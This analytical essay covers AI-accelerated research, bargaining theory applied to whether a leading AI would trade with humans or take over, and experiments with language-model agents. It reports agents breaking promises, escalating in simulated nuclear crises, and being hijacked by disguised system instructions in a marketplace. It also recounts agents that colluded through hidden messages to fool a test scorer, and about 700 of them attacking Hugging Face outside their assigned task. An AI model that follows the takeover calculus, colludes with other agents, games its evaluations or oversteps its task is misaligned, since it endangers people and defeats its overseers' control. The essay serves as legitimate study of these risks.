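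Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that, by Anthropic's own published measure, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Claude led a task if it did most of the work from a general instruction while a person supervised. In at least 90% of the work, Claude either led or collaborated closely with people, but it was not fully autonomous in any area the company measured. About 30,000 AI agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time.

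These figures measure who does the work, not how fast it goes. If AI did 26% of the tasks instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. Anthropic built its index from Slack messages and other internal records, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledged that there is no standard method and that having AIs evaluate AI-generated work is risky. The rise since February is so large that it is probably real, but the exact percentage may not mean much.

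The remaining human work can also become the obstacle. As Claude wrote more of Anthropic's code, human review became the slowest step, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. AIs have also struggled to improve work that experts have already polished. In METR's test on the NanoGPT speedrun, six models with up to $10,000 each to spend started from a version that people had already made very fast, and they made only small contributions. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such an AI to a robot that helps pick apples. If the robot can reach only the low ones, its early success is a poor guide to how much of the tree it will clear.

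On 5 November 2026, METR published a study of Anthropic based on internal data and staff interviews. It found that the company's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI in research and did not think extra computing power explained it. In informal polls, some employees said the latest model made them up to twelve times faster.

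Twelve was the highest answer in casual polls, and people can work much faster on their own tasks without the company's research speeding up as much. It is therefore weak evidence of the tenfold gain that would have reached Cunningham and colleagues' threshold. The tests behind METR's figure favour tasks with easily checked answers, which may exaggerate the improvement, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so readers have to rely heavily on METR's judgement.

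A doubling of speed would matter if rivals didn't match it. The best score on Epoch's index has risen by about 14 points a year. If one company improved 1.9 times as fast and the others did not, it would gain about 13 points on them each year, which is more than the gap Epoch measured between open-weight models and the best models. Nothing like this had happened by November. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had only just overtaken Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on another index. Other leading companies are probably speeding up their research with AI too.

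Anthropic removed the evidence partly because it could help rivals keep up. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, said that explaining what caused the speed-up would be commercially damaging and "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He gave safety as a reason for the secrecy, since faster rivals would add to the risks that worried METR, but a company trying to protect its lead would also keep this secret. Rivals can study Anthropic's products and learn from their answers, but those answers may reveal little about how Anthropic sped up its own research.

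## Whether an AI with a lead gains more from trade or from war

An AI with a lead that rivals can't copy might still do better by making a deal than by attempting a takeover, even if it expects to win, because the winner of a fight loses something too. Political scientists have studied this problem for decades, because countries also face rivals that no higher authority controls, and most of their disputes don't end in war.

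### Why both sides can gain from a deal

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why countries ever fight if both sides know that war will be costly. Suppose two people can keep $100 if they agree how to split it. Either can instead start a fight that costs each $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is worth $30 to each on average, so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30. An explanation of war therefore has to show why the two sides can't reach such a deal, not just that one of them expects to gain from fighting.

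The same reasoning applies when one side is much stronger. Suppose an AI with a lead has a 90% chance of winning a war, and each side would lose the equivalent of 5% of the prize by fighting. War is then worth 85% of the prize to the AI and 5% to its opponent, which might be another AI, a government or all of humanity. Both sides prefer any deal that gives the AI between 85% and 95% to war, but such a deal leaves the weaker side with only 5% to 15%.

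The weaker side's share can be much smaller than that, because it can bargain only with the losses it could impose. If the AI is certain to win and would lose the equivalent of a thousandth of the prize in a war, it has no selfish reason to leave anyone more than a thousandth.

Yudkowsky compares an AI getting 10 utilons from trading with it getting 1,000 from taking over. These payoffs don't show that the AI would fight, because it could instead threaten a takeover and demand nearly everything. If it would lose 20 utilons in the takeover, it should prefer any deal worth more than 980. A deal that avoided the fight would therefore leave everyone else with less than 2% of the 1,000 utilons.

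Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies this theory only to AIs with roughly human-level power. He thinks strategic models don't apply to people who step on anthills, because a very strong party loses almost nothing by fighting. The theory's arithmetic still works in that case, but it gives the ants a share close to zero.

### Misjudging the other side

One reason deals fail is that each side knows things about its own strength that the other doesn't. If both players in the $100 example are sure they would win, each values fighting at $80, and no split can give them both that much. They could correct the mistake by sharing what they know, but each gains by exaggerating its strength or hiding its plans.

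Fearon used the war of 1904 between Russia and Japan as an example. Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win, while Japan's chief of staff put his country's odds at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces and knew how much its own army had improved. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and Japan might have ruined its plan for winning by revealing it. Russia therefore refused to make real concessions, and Japan attacked.

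An AI with secret abilities would have the same difficulty. It would have to show humans what it could do before they accepted its terms, and they might learn from the demonstration how to defend themselves. Goldstein expects misjudgements to be especially likely between AIs and humans, because AI capabilities are hard to measure, researchers can't reliably interpret what happens inside the systems, and nobody has experience of such a war or its weapons. He recommends more work on measuring what AIs can do.

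Better information doesn't always prevent war, though. Powell (2006) pointed out in *War as a Commitment Problem* that Britain and France made larger and larger concessions in the 1930s while they were unsure what Hitler wanted. Britain became more willing to fight as it learned that nothing it was prepared to give would satisfy him. Humans who measured an AI accurately might likewise conclude that they had to attack it while they still could.

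### Stakes that nobody can divide

Deals might also fail because the prize can't be split. The dispute that set off the Franco-Prussian War was over which prince would take the Spanish throne, which couldn't be shared. Fearon didn't find this explanation very convincing, since countries can usually pay each other or make concessions on something else.

Powell went further and argued that two sides can always replace a war with a lottery. If war would give an AI a 0.9 chance of winning and destroy a tenth of the prize, both sides do better by drawing lots for the whole prize at the same odds. *Freeing Thucydides* argues the same about AIs, claiming that rational agents would prefer a suitably weighted lottery to a costly fight even if their goals were mutually exclusive.

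Control of the world could in effect be divided, because a singleton (a single agent in control) could spend its resources on several parties' goals. A lottery for control is harder to arrange, because the loser would still have its weapons and might fight anyway. Powell therefore treats indivisible stakes as one case of a more general problem, that neither side can be sure the other will keep its word.

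### Promises that the stronger side won't keep

A commitment problem can cause war even when both sides know each other's strength exactly. The following example simplifies Powell's model and uses invented numbers. Suppose a prize is worth 1 in every period, forever, and both sides have a discount factor of 0.9, so they value something next period at 0.9 of its value now. All the prizes together are then worth 10 today. One side is getting stronger, and its chance of winning a war is 0.5 now but will be 0.95 from the next period on. The winner would keep all the prizes, and each side would lose 0.5 once from the fighting.

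If the other side fights now, it can expect half of 10, minus the 0.5 it would lose by fighting, which is 4.5. If it waits, the rising side can offer it at most the whole of this period's prize, worth 1. From next period, the rising side could get 9 by fighting, so it can't credibly promise to leave the other side more than 1 of the 10 then available. That future 1 is worth 0.9 today, so waiting brings at most 1.9, and the other side fights.

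Now suppose that shared technology holds the rising side's later chance of winning at 0.55. The other side could still get 4 by fighting next period, which is worth 3.6 today. If the rising side also lets it have this period's prize, waiting is worth at least 4.6 to the other side, and peace can hold.

| Rising side's chance from next period | Other side's payoff from fighting now | Other side's payoff from waiting |
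|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 4.5 | At most 1.9 |
| 0.55 | 4.5 | At least 4.6, if it gets the whole first prize |

With these numbers, no peaceful deal works if the rising side's chance of winning a war jumps by more than about 16 percentage points. Spillovers can keep such jumps small, so how fast innovations spread affects whether there is a war.

In this example, the side about to fall behind attacks. Fearon emphasised that the bad terms it would have to accept later are enough to make it attack, even if it doesn't expect to be attacked. A government might therefore attack an AI project that had threatened nobody. James Miller hinted at this in a 2008 comment under *Billion Dollar Bots* by asking Hanson to consider what John von Neumann would do. Von Neumann had advocated a first strike on the Soviet Union.

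Spillovers can also give the leader a reason to attack. Suppose the leader has a 0.9 chance of winning now, but only a 0.5 chance once its rivals get its technology, which will happen soon. Fighting now is worth 8.5 to the leader, and waiting is worth less than 6. Innovations that spread from the start favour peace because they prevent a large lead from opening. But a leader that is already far ahead may attack if it learns that someone has stolen its methods, before it loses its advantage. This complicates Hanson's argument, since he treated leaks mainly as a limit on how far anyone could get ahead.

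A rising side can sometimes prevent an attack by giving away part of its new strength. Fearon gave the example of European diplomacy, in which countries that gained territory sometimes let their rivals gain some too. An AI project could similarly publish its methods or give other countries chips, but it would have to do this in a way it couldn't easily reverse.

The same kind of transfer is dangerous when it goes to the side that may break its word. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands that Stalin wanted to defend Leningrad, partly because it expected him to use them to demand more. The two countries fought a costly war that both would have liked to avoid. Humans would have the same worry if an AI asked for its own data centres. Making such transfers in small steps may help. According to Powell, Fearon later showed that two sides can go on bargaining over strategic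 territory without fighting if each transfer changes the odds of victory only slightly.

Surprise attacks create another commitment problem. Suppose the leader wins with probability 0.95 if it strikes first but only 0.8 if its rival does, and each side again loses 0.05 of the prize's value by fighting. The leader will hold back only if a deal gives it at least 0.9, while the rival will hold back only if the leader gets no more than 0.85. Both would still prefer a compromise to war, but neither could trust the other to stick to it. An AI that could disable its rivals' computers without warning might have an advantage of this size. Fearon doubted that first-strike advantages had often been enough to cause a war by themselves, and noted that leaders didn't reason this way even in July 1914.

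### Guarding, taxing and stealing

Peace costs something too if each side has to keep weapons to deter the other. Powell showed that a patient side may attack to stop paying for weapons. For example, if the two sides together spend 12% of their output on deterrence every year, and a war would permanently destroy 10% of it, at least one of them would rather fight. In 1953, President Eisenhower wrote that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship.

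AIs might make guarding easier, since software can watch many places at once. But a leading AI guarding against a rival would have to watch every large data centre, and new weapons might appear too quickly for any defence to stay effective. It is unclear which effect would be larger.

*Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson, 2025) compares trade with several kinds of theft. In its model, a non-friendly superintelligence wants zinc to make paperclips, and humans own the zinc. Its choice depends on how the humans can respond.

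| The humans' position | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| They can punish theft, and doing so costs them less than the theft would | It trades |
| They can't punish theft, but can move to another AI's territory | It takes a little at a time, if it is patient enough |
| They can neither punish theft nor leave | It taxes them, if it is patient enough |
| The AI has only one chance to take from them | It pays in advance, because they otherwise produce only what they need to live on |

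The second row depends on innovations spreading, because it requires several AIs of similar strength. It also requires them not to collude, since moving wouldn't help if they agreed to treat humans equally badly.

The case in the third row is like a dictatorship that wants its subjects to stay productive. Suppose that taking everything brings the AI 10 this year but only 1 in each later year, because people stop producing much, while a tax brings it 4 every year. The AI does better by taxing if it values income next year at least two-thirds as much as the same income this year. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient enough, since it can back itself up and has no natural lifespan. The worst outcome in his model occurs only if humans can't punish the AI or leave, and the AI cares little about the future.

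When power is shifting, patience can instead lead to war. In the earlier example, the declining side attacked because it cared about many future periods. With a discount factor of 0.5, it would get only 0.5 from fighting now, so it would do better to take this period's prize of 1 and wait. An AI that is too patient to rob its subjects may therefore still be willing to start a war to protect its position.

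The last row of the table is the most surprising, but like the third, it assumes that the AI needs people to produce the zinc. If machines could get more zinc out of the land once the humans had gone, the AI would earn more by seizing the land. Thompson appeals to humans' comparative advantage in simple work, but comparative advantage did not keep horses from being replaced by machines. He also accepts that his patient ruler might be a slave owner who keeps people fed and healthy so that they produce more.

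### Trade and peace between countries

In *Make Trade Not War?*, Martin, Mayer and Thoenig (2008) argue that two countries that trade a lot with each other are less likely to let a dispute escalate, because they would lose that trade. But they also argue that a country open to global trade depends less on any one partner, so it loses less by fighting that partner. They found both effects in data on military conflicts from 1950 to 2000, and the effect of trade was large for countries close to each other.

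Civil wars show a similar pattern. In *Civil Wars and International Trade* (2008), the same economists concluded that openness to trade may deter the most destructive civil wars but make smaller ones more likely, since foreign trade can replace trade within the country.

These results suggest that dependence on a particular partner does more to prevent conflict than trade in general. This supports the worry that AIs that mostly traded with each other would lose little by attacking humans. If innovations spread more widely, that could increase the risk, because each AI would have more partners to choose from.

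The countries in these studies also needed human workers. *AGI & War* replies to Garett Jones's suggestion that superintelligence might be safe because powerful parties today find it better to trade with weak ones than to destroy them. According to the essay, most of the value of production now goes to people, so killing them destroys most of what a conqueror could gain. AIs that could do the same work would remove that reason for restraint.

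### The leader that sells but keeps its methods secret

A leader that sells its products but hides its methods, like the stealthy em team Shulman imagined, has a reason to keep the peace for a while because it needs its customers' money and perhaps their chips. The customers also need its products, but the leader's advantage may keep growing.

Suppose the seller is the rising side in the earlier example, and its customers don't know that its chance of winning is about to jump from 0.5 to 0.95. They would attack now if they knew, but instead they keep buying. Next period the seller reveals its strength and demands 9 of the 10 units of value in the future prizes. The customers accept because they would get nothing on average by fighting. Secrecy has prevented fighting, but the seller still ends up with almost everything, which would count as war in Hanson's broad sense of the word.

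Secrecy is more dangerous if customers become suspicious. A seller with only a small lead can't easily prove that the lead is small without opening its methods to inspection, and rivals could then copy them. Outside inspectors might measure the seller's abilities without publishing its methods, but customers would have to trust the inspectors.

An AI's long record of peaceful trade is weak evidence about what it will do later. An AI that plans to attack once it is sure of winning has the same reasons to treat its customers well in the meantime as one that always means to trade. What it sells is better evidence, because tools for AI research help customers catch up, while medicines give them little power to resist it.

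### What AIs could do differently

Two AIs might solve commitment problems by reading each other's code. For example, each could run a program that cooperates only if the other is running an exact copy of it. Neither could then gain by switching to a program that cheats, because the other would see the change and stop cooperating.

Real AIs would be much harder to check. Researchers can't reliably predict from a model's weights how it will behave. An AI would also have to prove that the code it showed was the code in control, and that it had no hidden copies. Inspection might also reveal the discoveries behind its lead, unless the inspectors forgot what they had seen, as in Shulman's scheme.

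AIs could also merge their goals. If one wants paperclips and the other wants staples, they could build a new AI that values both and give it all their resources. In the example with the rising side, each could get 4.5 out of 10 by fighting now, so both would gain from a merger that gave each side's goal between 45% and 55% of the resources. The expected jump to 0.95 would no longer matter, because the rising side would no longer control anything it could use to break the deal. The handover would still be risky, since an AI that gave up its resources first could lose them all. *Freeing Thucydides* acknowledges serious open questions about how AIs would make a deal with each other.

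Backups could make war less likely in one way and more likely in another. Fearon described two gunslingers who would each like to shoot the other in the back, though both prefer peace to a duel. Meeting repeatedly doesn't help them cooperate, because whoever is shot can't retaliate. An AI with hidden copies could retaliate, so a surprise attack on it would be less decisive. But it would also have less to fear from starting a war. If each side lost only 0.005 of the prize by fighting, instead of 0.05, a leader with a 0.9 chance of winning would accept no less than 0.895 of the prize.

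A leader's caution usually helps the weaker side. Suppose the leader's satisfaction rises with the square root of its share, so each additional gain matters less to it. It would accept a guaranteed 81% instead of a 90% chance of winning everything, even if war destroyed nothing. An AI that valued every paperclip equally would demand at least 90%. Nobody knows whether advanced AIs would have goals like that.

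Goldstein adds that AIs and humans may find it harder than countries do to limit a war once it starts. Countries can agree to spare cities and prisoners because both sides have them, but AIs may have neither. He suggests giving AIs territory of their own, or a role in democratic politics, so that the two sides have more in common to protect.

### Barnett's argument and the replies

Matthew Barnett, of the AI company Mechanize, has argued that an AI with different goals would more likely negotiate with humans than fight them, because war usually leaves both sides worse off than a settlement would. He sees no good reason to expect the problems that usually make deals fail. Others who take this view add that an AI could get rich legally, while a takeover plan might fail or be discovered, especially if it needed many allies. Barnett still put the chance that misaligned AI directly causes human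 extinction at about 5%, if AI transforms the world this century.

Critics reply that humans could bargain for no more than the AI would have to give up to get rid of them. Barnett suggested that people might live well on a tiny share of a vastly larger economy. But they would first have to survive until the economy grew that large, and they need much more than a tiny share of what exists now. Even at the population density of Bangladesh, everyone alive today would take up about 4% of the world's land, and farms use about a third of the world's land. An AI trying to expand quickly might want those resources most at the beginning.

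Commitment is also a problem for Barnett's argument. If the AI keeps getting stronger, it has less and less to lose by breaking the deal. Humans might protect themselves with a device that destroys valuable resources if the AI attacks, but the device would have to remain effective and beyond the AI's control. The bargaining theory also treats each side as a single rational actor, which describes humanity poorly.

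People who expect AIs to take what they want often point out that humans don't trade with ants. One answer is that ants could do useful work, such as cleaning hard-to-reach places, if humans could explain the job to them. AIs and humans can talk to each other, but that wouldn't make people worth hiring if a machine could do the same work with fewer resources.

Much of the disagreement depends on how easy a takeover would be. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* argues that the classic arguments for AI risk rely heavily on the assumption that AIs could take over very easily and in many different ways. Without that assumption, an AI's choice is much more complex. Barnett's argument is strongest during a gradual transition, when AIs still need human cooperation and would lose a lot if an attack failed. But if their power grew quickly during that period, humans would have little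 reason to trust a deal that the AIs could soon break without losing much.

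## How AI agents behave when they can share, bargain or attack

Bargaining theory assumes rational rivals, and real AI agents may not behave like them. Researchers have watched language models haggle over goods, break promises to each other and lead imaginary countries through nuclear crises. In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's agents attacked a real company.

### Buying and selling

In December 2025, Anthropic ran a week-long market for 69 of its employees. Claude interviewed them about what they wanted to buy and sell and at what prices. Each employee's agent then had $100 to spend and did all the bargaining without consulting anyone. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports that the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, including one in which an agent bought a man the same snowboard he already owned. The employees then exchanged the real goods.

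Anthropic ran three other versions of the market at the same time, in which no goods changed hands. In two of them, each employee had an even chance of getting the company's smallest model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of its best one, Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, Opus got about $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. Each difference was more than a tenth of the average price, which was about $20. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, and Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38.

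People with the weaker agent, Haiku, didn't seem to notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated their deals 4.06 on average, and people with Opus rated theirs 4.05. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku had got them. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference to its prices.

The stronger model therefore got a larger share, but the weaker one probably still gained from most deals, since either agent could refuse a deal. But this was a friendly market among colleagues, and Anthropic warned that agents working for competing companies might have very different incentives.

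Other studies reached different conclusions about how much a model's ability matters. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) found that larger models got bigger discounts as buyers and higher profits as sellers in simulated consumer purchases. But *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) found no consistent link between size and results, except among Google's Gemini models. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) found that the split in supply-chain negotiations depended on which company had made the model. Training may give a model bargaining habits that have little to do with how capable it is. Anthropic compared two of its own models, so its result is a poor guide to how models from different companies would fare against each other.

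Agents also miss deals that would help both sides. If a buyer cares most about quick delivery and a seller cares most about price, the buyer should offer more money for faster delivery. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) found that agents can usually say what the other side wants, but don't reliably use this knowledge to exchange concessions.

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a larger simulated market at Microsoft, with up to 100 agents acting for customers and 300 for businesses. A customer might want certain dishes from a restaurant with parking, and an order missing any one of these was worth nothing. When the customers' agents saw only the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible result. Both did worse with an ordinary search. Increasing the number of search results from three to a hundred reduced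 customers' gains by 4% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 (with minimal reasoning) and 65% for Claude Sonnet 4.

One likely reason is that agents accepted the first offer they received between 60% and 100% of the time, and hardly ever accepted the third. Competition does little to protect customers whose agents don't compare offers, and a fast AI could take business from a slower one with a better offer.

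Bansal and colleagues also had some businesses cheat by putting fake awards, invented reviews or text disguised as system instructions in their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of this, but GPT-4o and two smaller open-weight models were much easier to fool. The disguised instructions often got them to send all their payments to the cheating business. Because the researchers planned the cheating themselves, the experiment doesn't test whether a strong agent would choose to exploit a weak one.

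### Keeping promises

All these markets enforced their deals. Without enforcement, each side has to rely on the other's promises, and current models often break theirs.

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) tested nine leading models in games where each player publicly announced a move before choosing one. On average, the models broke these promises in 56.6% of scenarios. In games with only two possible moves, they did so more than 70% of the time when it was profitable. In most cases, a model's written reasoning showed no sign that it was aware of breaking a promise.

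Each game was played only once, so a model couldn't lose future deals by getting a bad reputation, and a purely selfish player would have had no reason to keep its word. Many people would still feel some obligation to do so, but the models' training doesn't seem to have given them a strong habit of keeping promises to other players.

Reputation matters more in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven European powers negotiate freely but can break their agreements. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) found that models broke 60% to 78% of their promises to support another player or join an attack. They kept promises to defend or stay neutral more often. They betrayed their immediate neighbours more than they betrayed other players, although neighbours are also the most natural early allies.

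Betrayal is a normal part of Diplomacy, so a model that never betrayed anyone would be playing badly. The pattern also makes sense because a player gives up very little by staying neutral, but uses up a move by helping another player. An AI might likewise keep a promise to leave humans alone as long as it gave up almost nothing by doing so.

### Simulated nuclear crises

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Each turn, both leaders announced what they intended to do, then chose what they would actually do without seeing the other's choice. Their options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a leader's choice with a more aggressive one to represent an accident.

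| Model | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | Games in which it at least threatened a strategic nuclear attack | Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars were accidents, though it had already chosen extreme actions when they happened. Gemini chose all-out war deliberately once.

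The models could make eight kinds of concession, from a very small one to surrender, but never made any, even when they were losing. The mildest action they chose, in 6.9% of their decisions, was to return to the starting position. Threats led to further escalation more often than they made the other side give way. Without concessions, the models had little chance of reaching the kind of compromise that Fearon thought rivals could usually find.

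Claude and GPT-5.2 did what they had announced 72% to 75% of the time, and Gemini did so only half the time. When little was at stake, 84% of Claude's actions matched its announcements. Once a crisis became nuclear, Claude usually went further than it had said it would, so an opponent that trusted it because of its early record would have been misled.

GPT-5.2's behavior changed most when it faced a deadline. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of games without a deadline and in every game with one. A player that will lose for good on a known date has little reason to wait, much like the declining side in Powell's model of war. Payne noted that the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so the deadlines may not explain the whole change.

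Other wargames have had similar results. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier study in which eight agents represented different countries for 14 simulated days. All five models tested were prone to sudden escalation, and none de-escalated during a simulation. Payne cites another study in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

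These results are worrying if governments want to use such models as advisers, but they are weaker evidence about what an AI would do for its own reasons. Payne's games all began with a crisis, and the models lost nothing when simulated cities were destroyed. The models may also have been imitating the kind of confrontation described in their training data.

### When successful strategies spread

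Repeated games can test whether agents learn to cooperate when they can copy what has worked for others.

In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had 12 agents play a game, each starting with 10 units. In every round the agents meet in new pairs, and one of each pair can give units to the other, who receives twice as many. All of them gain if everyone gives, but each can do better in the short run by keeping its units. The giver can see how generous its partner was last time, so an agent that gives little may receive less later. After 12 rounds the richer half survive. New agents then read the survivors' strategies, write their own and join the next game.

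Over ten generations, Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents learned to cooperate in three of five runs. The first agents gave away an average of between 50% and 54% of their units in those runs, and 44% and 47% in the other two, so a small difference at the start may have decided the outcome. GPT-4o agents became slightly less cooperative in all five runs, and cooperation among Gemini 1.5 Flash agents grew and then collapsed in several runs.

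Punishment can help people cooperate, so Vallinder and Hughes also let agents spend some of their own wealth to destroy twice that amount of a partner's. Claude did better on average with this option, although it punished partners in only 0.06% of encounters. Gemini did so in 14% and ended up much poorer.

These models are now old, and copying successful strategies may not have caused the trends. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) notes that the agents may have shifted the strategies in the same direction each time they rewrote them. Vallinder and Hughes had seen signs of this. Claude's new agents were often more generous than the survivors they learned from, and GPT-4o's were often less generous.

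In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in much larger groups. They had Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini write strategies for three games and turn them into computer programs. Some strategies were meant to benefit the group and others only the player. In a simulation, 512 users ran the programs and tended to switch to the model and attitude (selfish or group-minded) of users who earned more. In larger groups, selfish strategies took over and left everyone worse off.

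One of the games shows why group size matters. Each player can keep one unit or put it into a common fund, which doubles in value before everyone gets an equal share. If all contribute, each ends up with two units instead of one. But a player who contributes gets back only half of its own unit in a group of 4 and about 3% of it in a group of 64, so it loses more by contributing in the larger group.

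In this experiment, cooperation collapsed because a successful strategy spread. If one user earns more by being selfish and others copy that user, they all end up poorer. This is evidence against the idea that the spread of innovations brings peace by itself. But Willis and colleagues made the players anonymous and gave them no way to communicate, so they had none of the contracts and courts that Hanson expected to make cooperation possible.

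### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on hacking tasks that each was supposed to do alone. Some tasks were impossible because of mistakes in the test, and agents given these tasks looked for ways to cheat. They found a way to leave messages for each other. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could fool it.

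Findings spread quickly. More than 50 agents were taking part within a few hours of the first message, and by pooling what they learned, they did things none could have done alone. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, wrote in a summary with the same title that hundreds of agents were using one agent's discovery within hours. By comparison, information took about a year to leak between the rival manufacturers Mansfield studied.

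But these agents were not rivals. Most of the activity came from a single internal OpenAI model, with GPT-5.6 Sol responsible for roughly 5%, so nearly all the agents had the same abilities. They also shared a goal, and a way of fooling the scorer would help all of them. The incident shows how fast a discovery can spread when the agent that made it is willing to share it, but not how fast one would leak from an AI that was trying to keep it secret.

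The agents organised themselves well. One handed out about a tenth of all assignments during its active periods, and others risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. Taking that risk looks a little like the self-sacrifice that Shulman expected among copies of one em. However, an agent with an impossible task had little to lose, so it may have been less of a sacrifice than it seems.

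The attack also resembles Yudkowsky's fallback scenario, in which AIs cooperate at the expense of outsiders. Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task and joined anyway. At least one refused because it considered the activity malicious, according to a passage from the report quoted on the forum LessWrong. But OpenAI had assigned these agents hacking tasks, so attacking a computer system was close to what they were already doing. They also had no obvious way to trade for the information.

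METR's account has gaps. The investigators had more than a thousand very long records to read and relied heavily on AI agents that were often unreliable. Their data missed a small part of the activity. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although METR said the report noted any missing information that was important to its conclusions.

### No property and no decisive lead

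All the models in these studies learned from human writing, which includes many accounts of bargaining, betrayal and war. They may imitate what people do in these situations instead of working out what would best serve a goal of their own. Vallinder and Hughes also warned that a particular game may appear more often in one model's training data than in another's. An AI that learned mainly by trial and error, or had very different goals, might cooperate more than these models, or much less.

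These agents also owned nothing that would last beyond the task. When an agent in Anthropic's market got a bad price, the employee it represented lost money. Testing whether property rights would prevent conflict, as Salib and Goldstein hope, would require agents that keep their gains and care about losing them.

None of the agents had a decisive lead either. Opus was a few dollars better than Haiku at haggling, but it couldn't take the goods without paying. The market experiments let agents trade or refuse, while Payne's crises gave them many ways to attack and no trade that an attack could disrupt. A better test would give one agent a growing advantage, let it keep whatever it gained, and let it choose between trading and taking in every round. Even then, a model that recognised the test as a game might behave differently when it had something real to win.
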